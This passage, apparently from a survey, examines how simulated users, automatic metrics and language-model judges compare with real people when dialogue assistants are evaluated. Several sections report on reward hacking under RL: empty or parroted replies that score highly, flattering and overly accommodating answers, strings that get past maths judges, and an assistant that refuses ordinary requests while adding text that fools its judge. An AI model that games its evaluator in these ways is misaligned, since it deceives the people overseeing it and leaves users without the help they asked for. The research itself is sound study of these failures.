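In both groups, the policy that did better with people was the one chosen on the simulator it had not trained with. Kreyssig and colleagues see this as evidence that policies overfit to their training simulator. But the differences are only 1.6 and 1.5 points, with margins of error of about five points. If the simulator used for selection made no difference, both comparisons would still come out this way one time in four. The two policies trained with the neural simulator also differ in training length, with 1,000 conversations for the one that scored 93.4% and 4,000 for the one that scored 91.8%. Even the difference between the two groups, 92.6% against 89.3%, is slightly smaller than its margin of error.

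The human results also show that a low score with a second simulator is a poor estimate of success with people. The best of the agenda-trained policies succeeded in only 71.5% of its conversations with the neural simulator, but in 90% with people. Easier conditions may explain part of this difference, because the workers received only goals that the system could fulfil and judged their own success. A low score is still a useful sign that a policy depends on the simulator used to train it, but a high score gives limited reassurance, especially if both simulators learned from the same corpus and could share the same faults.

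### Assistants trained with language-model users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested more directly whether training with a simulator helps people. They trained several copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, and changed only the simulated user. All the main simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter language model. Three of them were prompted to play a user. The simplest was given little more than the user's aim, another started from a real user's opening message, and the third had a personality, such as being impatient. For the fourth, they fine-tuned the model on messages that people had typed to OpenAI's models, taken from the WildChat collection. Two other language models scored each finished conversation from 0 to 10, and the average was the reward.

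Then 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. On each of at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and picked the better one. They chose the assistant trained with the simplest role-playing simulator over the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, with a 95% interval of 46.5% to 54.9%. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% of those with the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator, and both intervals lie above 50%.

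Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants with different simulators. The table shows the average scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100. The last column is for a simulator that was fine-tuned on later conversations and was not used to train any of the assistants.

| Assistant | Simplest role-play simulator | Fine-tuned simulator | Second fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
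| Trained with role-play | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The role-play-trained assistant gained 20 points when tested in the usual way, with the simulator it was trained on, but people did not prefer it to the untrained assistant. The same simulator gave the two trained assistants almost equal scores, 88.5 and 88.7. With the fine-tuned simulators, their scores were about 10 points apart, and the assistant that people preferred scored higher.

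Even with the fine-tuned simulators, the role-play-trained assistant still scored too high, 12 points above the untrained one. A likely reason is that the same two judge models supplied both the training reward and these scores. Changing the simulator cannot show whether an assistant has learned to produce what those judges score highly.

Suh and colleagues used different judges for WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 stored conversations in which the assistant writes only the last reply. Three other language models checked each reply against a checklist for that conversation. The role-play-trained assistant beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time and lost to the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator 63.9% of the time. This offline test ranked the assistants in much the same order as people did. Agreement was more likely here because nobody had trained an assistant on the checklists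 and each reply followed a real conversation instead of a pseudo-dialogue. However, WildBench draws its conversations from WildChat, which may have helped the assistant whose simulator was also trained on WildChat.

On WildBench, giving the role-playing simulator a personality produced a better assistant, but fine-tuning the simulator on human messages worked better still. Using newer and larger models for role-play brought no significant gain. Size did help fine-tuned simulators, as the assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter simulator beat the one trained with the 14-billion version 56.8% of the time. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently when it plays a user but does not necessarily behave more like one.

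The human study covered only writing tasks and one small assistant, so its results may not hold for booking tasks or much stronger models. It also left out the assistants trained with the more elaborate role-playing simulators, so we don't know whether people would have noticed those improvements.

### A higher reward with fewer successful searches

In tests with people, a trained system can also earn a higher reward than a simpler one but succeed less often. *Dialogue Management for Interactive API Search* (Eberhart and McMillan, 2021) trained a policy that helps programmers find the right function in a software library, and compared it with a simple policy that lists the top six results, as a search engine does. The reward used in the comparison subtracted 1 for every turn. It subtracted a further 0.3 for showing a list of results and 0.5 for showing a full page of documentation, unless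 the user had asked for them.

In 1,000 simulated searches of one library, the learned policy averaged −13.32 and the simple one −15.02. Four professional programmers then used the policies for six search tasks each.

| Policy | Average reward with programmers | Successful searches |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | −12.01 | 58% |
| Simple list | −16.69 | 75% |

Eberhart and McMillan explain that the simple policy can show up to 150 functions over 25 turns, which is slow but likely to include the right one. The reward definition probably contributed too. The policy had earned extra points for success during training, but the reward in the table includes nothing for finding the function. This matters little with the simulator, because the simulated user normally continues until it finds its target or runs out of turns, so a short conversation is a successful one. But a programmer can settle on the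 wrong function after three turns, and that conversation still scores well because it was short.

The reversal could easily be due to chance. The success rates correspond to 7 and 9 successful searches out of 12. Each programmer also used only one of the two policies, so the gap may reflect the programmers' skill more than the policies.

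## Open-domain chatbots in competitions and under learned metrics

Open-domain chats have no goal to check, so developers can't measure a success rate and have used other scores instead. The three most common compare the system with a stored human conversation.

Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the human's next line. Hits@1 is how often the model picks the human's actual next line from a list that also contains 19 random lines, so guessing scores 5%. F1 measures how many words the system's reply shares with the human's. If a user asks "Do you have any pets?", the human in the dataset answered "yes I have two cats", and the system replies "I have cats", then all three of the system's words are in the human's answer (precision 1), and they cover three of its five words (recall 0.6). F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.75, or 75 on the usual scale. "No, sadly" is just as good an answer,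 but it scores zero because it shares no words with the human's.

### ConvAI2

*The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 competition that used all three scores and then had people talk to the best entries. The task was small talk between strangers, each assigned a profile of a few sentences such as "I am an artist". The organisers ranked 23 teams by their best placing on any of the three scores and invited the top seven to the human evaluation, and six took part.

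Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chatted with a bot for four to six turns each and then rated, from 1 to 4, how much they had enjoyed the conversation. Each bot had 100 conversations. A dash means the team has no score on that metric.

| System | Perplexity | Hits@1 | F1 | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | – | 17.1% | 17.77 | 3.11 |
| Hugging Face | 16.28 | 80.7% | 19.5 | 2.68 |
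| Little Baby | – | 64.8% | – | 2.44 |
| Organisers' retrieval baseline | – | 55.2% | 11.9 | 2.44 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 29.94 | 13.8% | 16.91 | 2.33 |
| Happy Minions | 29.01 | – | 16.01 | 1.92 |
| ADAPT Centre | 31.4 | – | 18.39 | 1.60 |
| Humans | – | – | – | 3.48 |

Hugging Face did best on all three automatic metrics, but workers enjoyed talking to Lost in Conversation more. Dinan and colleagues report that the difference was statistically significant. Two annotators also rated a sample of both teams' conversations without knowing which bot was which, and both gave Lost in Conversation the higher average score.

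The size of Lost in Conversation's lead over Hugging Face depends on the evaluation method. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, showed new workers pairs of conversations from the competition and asked which bot they would prefer for a long conversation. Lost in Conversation won only 54% of its comparisons with Hugging Face. When each bot talked to a copy of itself instead, Lost in Conversation won 81%, and Hugging Face came last of seven bots because its conversations quickly degenerated.

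F1 was also a poor predictor of enjoyment for the other systems. ADAPT Centre had the second-best F1 in the competition and the lowest enjoyment score. Across the six bots in the table with both scores, the rank correlation is 0.14, although six systems are too few to establish much. The organisers also found that a bot that always answered "i am you to do and your is like" would have had an F1 of 19.6, higher than every entry. The words in that sentence are common, and some of them appear in almost any reply.

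In the competition's second human evaluation, volunteers talked to the bots through Facebook Messenger and Telegram. This was closer to ordinary use, but many of the conversations were senseless or offensive. In one, the volunteer wrote little except "Bye" and gave the bot 5 out of 5. The organisers had no systematic way to separate such conversations from serious ones, so they discarded all the volunteers' results.

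### Too many questions

Dinan and colleagues examined the workers' conversations to find out why Hugging Face lost. The annotators complained that it asked too many questions. In its 100 conversations, it began a reply with a question word 107 times, compared with 12 times for humans. Repetition did not explain the loss, since Hugging Face repeated itself less than Lost in Conversation did.

None of the three automatic scores can detect this habit, because they evaluate one line at a time, always as the next line of a human conversation. Each question may be a sensible next line, even though a bot that asks one every turn is tiresome to talk to.

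The organisers offer this explanation only tentatively, but a related experiment is consistent with it. In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues built a chatbot whose question rate they could set in advance. They sorted training replies into eleven groups containing from 0% to 100% questions and gave the model the group number with each reply, so that it learned to ask more or fewer questions depending on the number. They also controlled repetition and how specific the replies were. Adjusting all three made the bot significantly more engaging, though this doesn't isolate the effect of questions. Their best version matched Lost in Conversation, which had learned from much more data.

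ConvAI2 is weak evidence that optimisation made a metric fail, although it is often used as a first example of a metric failing. In *TransferTransfo*, Wolf, Sanh and colleagues (2019) built the Hugging Face bot from a language model trained on about 7,000 books. They then trained it on two tasks at once. The first was predicting the next word, which lowers perplexity. The second was telling the real next line from a few random ones, which is a smaller version of hits@1. The bot also used the second task to choose among its candidate replies.

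Hugging Face trained for two of the three scores, but it did so by learning from human examples and did not use RL to maximise any of the three. Its large lead on hits@1 probably reflects the second task more than any difference in conversation, since the retrieval baseline also scored 55.2% and people liked it less than Lost in Conversation. Nobody tested an earlier version of the Hugging Face bot with people, so the competition can't show that training for the scores made it worse. The simpler explanation is that the scores never measured the balance of questions and answers.

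### A competition with static and interactive tests

The organisers of a later competition tried to avoid a repeat of ConvAI2 by giving teams human ratings throughout. *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (Mehri, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes the competition's two parts. In the static part, 33 systems each wrote the next line for stored conversations, and paid workers rated 100 lines per system. In the interactive part, eleven systems, including two baselines, chatted with unpaid users who were recruited through Facebook advertisements and could leave at any time. Workers then rated about 200 of each system's conversations.

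The table shows how well each automatic score ranked the systems compared with the workers' overall ratings.

| Part | Score | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Static | METEOR (words shared with the human's line) | 0.23 |
| Static | BERTscore (similarity in meaning to the human's line) | 0.22 |
| Static | USR (a trained model that needs no human line) | 0.35 |
| Interactive | FED (a language model that needs no human line) | 0.49 |
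| Interactive | Average number of turns | 0.94 |

In the static part, one of the three systems that the workers ranked joint first came 29th on METEOR, and the system with the best METEOR score came 11th with the workers. Mehri and colleagues suggest that the metrics gave low scores to systems not trained on the competition's own dataset, because their replies did not resemble it. The correlations were also low partly because the systems were so similar. Thirty-one of the 33 had average ratings between 4.03 and 4.28 out of 5, so ranking them correctly would have been hard even for a very good metric.

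With only eleven systems, FED's correlation of 0.49 could be due to chance. Mehri and colleagues write that FED correctly predicted the top two systems, but in their table its second-highest score belongs to the system the workers ranked tenth. Without that system, the correlation rises to 0.75.

The number of turns did far better. In hotel booking, a long conversation is a sign of trouble, as with LAVA's 26.6 turns per conversation. But an unpaid user who is only chatting can leave when bored, so a long conversation suggests interest. The 0.94 may somewhat overstate how well length tracks quality, because the workers saw the whole conversation and may have given longer ones more credit for depth. It also comes from a competition in which nobody is known to have trained a bot to keep users talking.

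The same team did best whether people rated single lines or whole conversations. Its two systems tied for first in the static evaluation and took the top two places in the interactive one. As with SOLOIST, a static test can identify a clear winner even if it is unreliable for ranking the other systems.

### Metrics that are trained models

USR is one of a group of neural-network metrics that take a conversation and score a possible next line. Since they don't need a human reply for comparison, developers can use them in live conversations and as a reward for training.

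Deriu and Cieliebak (2019), in *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement*, tried this with a metric called AutoJudge. They had five chatbots each talk to themselves, collected human ratings from 1 to 5 for 5,000 of the replies, and trained AutoJudge to predict the ratings with this formula:

score(c, r) = (cᵀMr − α) / β

Here c and r are lists of numbers that represent the conversation and the reply, M is a table of weights learned from the ratings, and α and β are constants. AutoJudge's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with human ratings on conversations it was not trained on, and still 0.54 when the replies came from a chatbot it was not trained on.

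Deriu and Cieliebak first used AutoJudge to choose among replies from all five chatbots at each turn. People rated the resulting conversations 3.47 on average, compared with 3.31 for the best single chatbot. With 100 conversations each, this gain could be noise, but the choices were at least sensible.

They then used AutoJudge's score as the reward for RL. The total reward rose from about 22 to 37 over 80 rounds of training, but by then the chatbot had learned to end its turn before writing anything, so every reply was empty.

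Deriu and Cieliebak think this happened because AutoJudge's training data contained good and bad replies from working chatbots but no empty ones, so its score for an empty reply was essentially arbitrary. This gap hardly mattered when AutoJudge chose among five ordinary replies, but RL could try any reply and kept whatever scored well. This is extremal Goodhart, as with the negotiators who repeated their demands. Adding artificial bad examples to the training data lowered AutoJudge's correlation with human judgments to 0.50 and did not fix the problem.

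### Optimising against a metric to test it

Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, turned this failure into a test. They took Blenderbot, a capable chatbot, and trained it by RL to maximise a metric's score. The chatbot's replies should improve if the metric is sound, but RL may exploit a weakness if the metric has one. For each of the 18 combinations of six metrics and three datasets, they did ten training runs and examined the one with the highest score.

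In all 18 cases, the chatbot ended up with one of three degenerate strategies. In 13, it gave the same reply whatever the user said. In three, it parroted earlier lines of the conversation with small changes. In the other two, it used a template, such as "i'm not sure if i'd like to …", and filled the gap with words from the conversation.

The table gives the results for DailyDialog, a dataset of everyday conversations. The second column is each metric's correlation with human ratings of ordinary replies. The last column is for replies that copy the conversation, which Deriu and colleagues tried separately.

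| Metric | Correlation with people | Human replies | Strategy found by RL | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, retrieval part | 0.56 | 0.928 | 0.998 (parrot) | 0.998 |
| USR, language-model part | 0.14 | 0.409 | 0.505 (fixed) | 0.811 |
| USR, combined | 0.56 | 7.904 | 7.091 (template) | 9.429 |
| ATT | 0.15 | 0.0006 | 0.435 (fixed) | 0.0002 |
| MAUDE | 0.21 | 0.898 | 0.985 (fixed) | 0.921 |
| BlenderLM | 0.20 | 0.183 | 0.239 (fixed) | 0.233 |

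The response that scored highest under MAUDE was "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" In one test conversation, it scored 0.99 out of 1 as a reply to someone who had just mentioned a business meeting. The highest-scoring responses under the ATT metric were strings of exclamation marks, asterisks and half-finished phrases.

Across the three datasets, the degenerate strategy outscored human replies in 15 of the 18 combinations. Some of these metrics were already poor. ATT's correlation with human ratings was slightly negative on one dataset, so its failure under optimisation is unsurprising. But the retrieval part of USR had the best or nearly the best correlation on every dataset, and RL exploited it too. A good correlation on ordinary chatbots' replies is therefore weak evidence that a metric will work well as a reward.

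The last column of the table shows that copying the conversation outscored human replies on the combined USR score on all three datasets. The templates scored below human replies only because RL had not found the best version of this trick. When RL fails to exploit a metric, the reason may simply be a poor search. ConvAI2 had already shown a sign of this weakness. When the organisers added the user's own last message to the list of possible next lines, most bots' hits@1 fell, because the bots favoured lines that shared words with that message.

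This is much stronger evidence of gaming the metric than the ConvAI2 results. Before RL, Blenderbot wrote normal replies, which workers rated 1.39 out of 2 on DailyDialog, compared with 1.78 for human replies. After RL, it asked everyone about their car, which is clearly worse, although nobody collected ratings at that stage.

### Language models as judges

By 2025 and 2026, many evaluators had replaced these metrics with a large language model that grades conversations according to written instructions. These model judges often agree well with people, especially when the criteria are concrete. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken assistants, gives its judge a checklist for each conversation and reports an agreement with human graders of 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), agreement was 0.70 on naturalness and 0.51 on coherence, but when people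 saw a clear difference in coherence between two systems, the judge ranked 84% of those pairs in the same order as people did. For therapy conversations in *StoryMI* (2026), however, the correlation between judges and people on coherence, naturalness and empathy was close to zero.

The attack that worked on the older metrics also works on these judges. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, 2026) trained a small language model on DailyDialog to write the next line of a conversation. The judge, another copy of the same model, compared each reply with the real human line and scored how similar its meaning was and how complete its information was. For the version that reasoned before replying, the score rose to about 1.8 out of 2.

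Two annotators then compared 100 of the model's replies with the human lines, without knowing which was which. The untrained model had a win rate of 36.5%, with ties also counting towards it. After training on the judge's score, the model won no comparisons. Its replies had become long and overly accommodating. Other training runs produced replies that listed several options in brackets, presumably so that one of them would match. Training the same model to imitate the human lines instead raised its win rate to 47.25%.

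This is some of the clearest evidence that optimisation can raise a score while making a chatbot worse, because people compared the model before and after training. But the test used single replies to stored conversations, so it doesn't show how the models would rank in live chat. The judge was also weak, and the same tricks were less effective on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that Gandhi and colleagues considered too expensive to use in training.

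Stronger judges can fail in a less obvious way. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges to imitate a large model, gpt-oss-120b, and used them as rewards for smaller assistants. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, the assistants earned nearly full marks from them, but scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually collapsed. When the judges reasoned before scoring, both scores rose, but the researchers read the answers and found that the best-scoring assistant was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that misled the judge into approving the refusal.

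The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 judges responses to stored requests, this eight-billion-parameter assistant scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Testing with a second judge is therefore a limited safeguard, as is testing with a second user simulator.

Not every weakness leads to gaming. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that check answers to maths problems, some of which accept a meaningless string such as "Thought process:" as correct. RL can reinforce such a string only if the system sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. The expected number of rewarded tricks per training step, which they call exposure, is therefore

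exposure = N × p × FPR

where N is the number of answers per step, p is how often the system produces the string, and FPR is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 answers, a string that makes up 4% of them and passes 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step.

In all 12 main training runs in which a system exploited the judge, it first adopted the trick with the highest exposure. Lyu and colleagues had to teach the systems the strings beforehand, because the original model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Without this preparation, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. One judge, xVerify, accepted almost none of the strings, and no system exploited it. But all of these judges had a correct answer to check against, which a judge of open-ended chat lacks.

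## Language-model assistants tested with benchmarks, simulated users and real users

In customer service, unlike open-ended chat, a program can often check whether the assistant did the right thing. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses such checks to test agents, which are language models that can use software tools as well as write messages. A second language model plays the customer. Researchers have widely adopted the benchmark, and in 2026 two groups replaced the simulated customer with real people to see how the results would change.

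### How τ-bench decides success

The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent gets a written policy and a set of tools that read or change a database. The shop's policy, for example, allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The simulated customer gets an instruction that the agent never sees.

In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only one of these things, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction so that the policy allows only one correct outcome. When the simulated customer ends the conversation, a program computes the reward:

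r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the correct actions produce, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the task requires. In the example, the agent has to return the bottle, change nothing else, and include "54.04" and "41.64" in its messages. The rest of its wording and the number of turns don't affect either factor.

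This check is stricter than the MultiWOZ success rate, which LAVA could pass by announcing a booking it had never made. The agent also has to work out what the customer wants, because it isn't given the correct dialogue state. But it still isn't penalised for reciting every price in the shop, since the program only checks whether the required figures appear. Yao and colleagues also note that an agent can earn the reward while breaking the policy, for instance by returning an item before the customer has confirmed.

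The simulated customer words its messages differently each time, so an agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent solves the same task in all of k runs. They estimate it from n runs of a task, of which c succeeded, and average over tasks:

pass^k = average of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. A task that the agent solves in 6 of 8 runs contributes 15/28, or 54%, to pass^2. GPT-4o, the best of the twelve models in the 2024 study, solved 61.2% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had the same 61.2% chance of success, pass^8 would be 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally.

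### Thirty-one simulated customers and 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people play the customers in all 165 tasks. The 451 participants all lived in the United States, and three of them attempted each task, playing the role given in its instruction. Zhou and colleagues then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

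The simulated customers were more polite, wordier and more similar to one another than the human customers were. The table compares people and GPT-4o in the customer's role.

| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain "please", "thanks" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

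In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, postcode and order number, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same details in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The conversation took eight turns with the person and three with the simulator. Simulators tended to tell the agent more at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they were more likely to suggest something else than to complain. In another task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The person replied "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add bags to that reservation anyway.

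GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them. That 14-point gap is too large to be chance, even allowing for the fact that this simulator was the most extreme of 31. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which cooperative simulated customers let the agent avoid the hard parts of the job. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate which of the simulated customers' habits make the tasks easier.

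The true gap may be larger, because Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations in which a language model judged that the participant had played the role and answered the survey properly. This check presumably removed some of the most confused or careless participants. But a simulator isn't necessarily realistic because the agent has a low success rate with it. The agent succeeded less often with all four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to behave like users or people than it did with real people, and Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the models' trouble following the task instructions.

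They also combined their measurements into an index of how closely each simulator resembles people, from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of participants scored 92.7 against one another. One part of the index compares the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers at five levels of task difficulty. Here Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an average gap of 8.1 points, the same as between separate groups of participants, although it ranked 28th of 31 on the whole index. GPT-5.1 ranked fourth on the index but had a gap of 17.2 points. A simulator can therefore sound unlike a customer and still give a good estimate of how often the agent succeeds.

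Making a simulator sound more human can make it worse at estimating an assistant's success rate with real users. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, which played the user, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. Over 50 tasks, the share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for human users, but the gap between success rates with simulated and human users grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

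### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

After each conversation, the participants filled in a survey. Zhou and colleagues had language models answer the same questions about the same conversations. GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average, rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than people did, on a scale with a range of two. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but was slightly less likely to rate the task as completed.

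The automatic reward also agreed poorly with people's judgments. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, compared with about 67% of those with a reward of 1. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the reward is largely unrelated to quality as people perceive it.

This doesn't show that the reward is wrong. In the 2020 dialogue competition, crowd workers accepted many incorrect answers because they couldn't see the database. Zhou and colleagues' participants could see some of the agent's tool calls, but they would still have had to notice that it had ordered the wrong lamp. The comparison also puts correct refusals at a disadvantage. When participants reported that the shop's or airline's policy had prevented the task, the conversation had earned the reward 81% of the time, even though the customer left without getting what they wanted. The benchmark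 also contains some faulty tasks. An agent could score well on the reward and poorly on the survey, or the reverse, because the reward measures whether it followed the rules and changed the right records, while the survey measures whether the customer left satisfied.

### Customers in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the agent throughout. They first changed only the model that played the customer, and ran all 115 shop tasks three times with each model.

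| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% ± 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% ± 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% ± 3.5 |

The top and bottom rows differ by almost 9 points. Some of that difference may be chance, because each row has only three runs and this is the largest of six possible comparisons. The wider spread across Zhou and colleagues' 31 simulators makes a real effect more likely.

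For the human study, Seshadri and colleagues selected 18 shop tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They set the levels by having GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times per task. The agent failed the hardest tasks in all five runs and completed the easiest in all five. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then attempted four tasks each.

Participants in the United States succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 50% for the simulated customer. But Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderately difficult ones. On the hardest tasks, where the simulated customer never succeeded, people succeeded 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, people succeeded 39.0% of the time.

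Part of this pattern would appear even if people and the simulator were equally successful. A task that fails in all five runs probably does so partly through bad luck, so its success rate should rise when anyone tries it again. If all true success rates were equally common, such a task would succeed in about 14% of later runs, and one that succeeded in three of the five would succeed in about 57%. Bad luck could therefore explain nearly half of the gap on the hardest tasks, but very little of the gap on the moderate ones. The moderate level contains only three tasks, though, so one unusual task could account for much of its gap.

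Seshadri and colleagues summarise the errors by averaging the absolute difference between people and simulator over the six levels, weighted by the number of human conversations at each:

error = Σ wᵢ |sᵢ(people) − sᵢ(simulator)|

The table shows the results for participants aged 18 to 34, with about 40 people per group.

| Group | Success rate | Average error of the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
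| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant. The error can't be negative, so random variation adds to it. With roughly 27 conversations per level, even a perfect simulator would show an error of about five points, and the differences between these groups are no larger than about six.

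The difference between dialects in the United States is much clearer. Across all ages, speakers of Standard American English (SAE) succeeded 50.6% of the time and speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) 39.4%. The difference remained significant (p < 0.001) after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% for SAE and 33.4% for AAVE), though only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. Participants reported their own dialect, and all the SAE speakers were white and all the AAVE speakers Black, so the study can't separate the effect of language from other differences between the groups. The simulator's single success rate was a better estimate for one group than for the other.

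Conversations with simulated customers and with people also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failures of each kind. They attributed 49% of the failures with simulated customers to the agent alone and 40% to the customer alone. With people, the figures were 24% and 62%. A developer who studies only simulated failures would therefore miss many of the problems that arise with people.

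However, some of these human failures may have no equivalent in a real shop. A participant who forgets an instruction to ask for an exchange fails the task, but a real customer who doesn't ask for one probably doesn't want one. Success rates with paid participants may therefore underestimate success with real customers, while rates with simulated customers tend to overestimate it.

### Why one agent is not enough to test a ranking

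Both studies kept the agent fixed, which is the right way to measure the effect of changing the customer. It also means that neither can show whether people would rank agents differently. For two agents A and B,

A's lead with people = A's lead in simulation − (A's drop − B's drop)

where each drop is how far an agent's success rate falls when people replace the simulator. Suppose A scores 80% and B 75% in simulation. If both lose 14 points, A still leads by five. If A relies on customers who volunteer every detail and loses 20 points while B loses 10, B wins by 65% to 60%. A study with one agent measures one drop, so it can't distinguish these cases.

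Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their study with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, but only with simulated customers, to test whether their ranking of simulators would hold. The ranking stayed largely the same.

A simulator that raises or lowers every agent's score can still change a published ranking if developers use different simulators. An agent tested with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer could score 8 points higher than an equally good agent tested with GPT-4o.

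### Nine assistants ranked by people

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, compared assistants using both real and simulated users. They had 107 paid workers hold 909 conversations with nine language models to get help with a maths problem or with writing a document such as an email or a story. The workers rated each assistant from 1 to 10. Dou and colleagues then used GPT-4o to simulate the users and rate the resulting conversations.

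The simulators had different amounts of information about the person they were imitating. The table gives rank and linear (Pearson) correlations between the simulated and human ratings of the nine assistants.

| Simulated user | Tutoring, rank | Documents, rank | Documents, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, with reasoning | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Also told how the person interacts | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.91 |
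| Full profile of the person | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.93 |

Every simulator ranked the assistants almost as people did for tutoring, but the order for documents was mostly wrong, even though the linear correlation with human ratings was above 0.9. People rated seven of the nine assistants between 8.45 and 8.82, and the two Phi-3 models, small models from Microsoft, at 7.45 and 5.92. The correlation was high because the simulators' scores separated the two weak assistants from the rest, but they didn't put the other seven in the right order.

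The order of the top seven assistants in the human ratings is itself very uncertain. When two workers wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point 42% of the time, and each assistant had 51 conversations. A perfect simulator might therefore have matched that order no better.

Dou and colleagues' main result is that user profiles raised the correlation in tutoring from 0.61 to 0.77, measured across 27 combinations of assistant and problem difficulty. For ranking the nine tutors, the basic prompt did at least as well as the profiles, and with only nine systems the small differences in the table mean little.

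The tutors' ranking in the human test also depends on what one measures. Workers gave the tutor Phi-3 medium the second-lowest rating, 5.67, but 79% of them got the right answer after talking to it, the highest share of any tutor. Across the nine tutors, the rank correlation between workers' ratings and the share of correct answers is about 0.3. This figure is rough because the workers chose their own problems and Phi-3 medium had just 33 usable conversations.

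### Close contests in newer tests

Rankings from simulated and real users also differed at the top in *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well models manage a user's emotions. People talked to two anonymous models about the same situation and chose the better one. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.82 with one simulator's ranking and 0.70 with another's, but both simulators placed people's top two models only in the middle. Each simulator also gave a higher score to its own model, a bias that can change a ranking even when no model has been trained on the benchmark.

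*GAUGE* (2026) measures how much harder it is to rank agents that perform similarly. It tests 25 agents without real users, so it uses a τ-bench-style automatic reward as the standard. A language-model judge ranked the agents in almost the same order as the reward did, with a rank correlation of 0.94, or 0.93 when another model simulated the users. But when two agents had nearly equal rewards, the judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time (guessing would give 50%), compared with under 1% when the rewards were far apart.

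The only test with real customers comes from Nubank, a Brazilian bank. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of an agent that had handled customers' questions about card deliveries. They used the same language-model judge to score 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones per version.

The main simulator, a commercial product called Snowglobe, ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. A simpler simulator, just a prompted language model, ranked the best version last. Both simulators used the same scenarios, so a developer's choice of simulator could have decided which version seemed fit to release.

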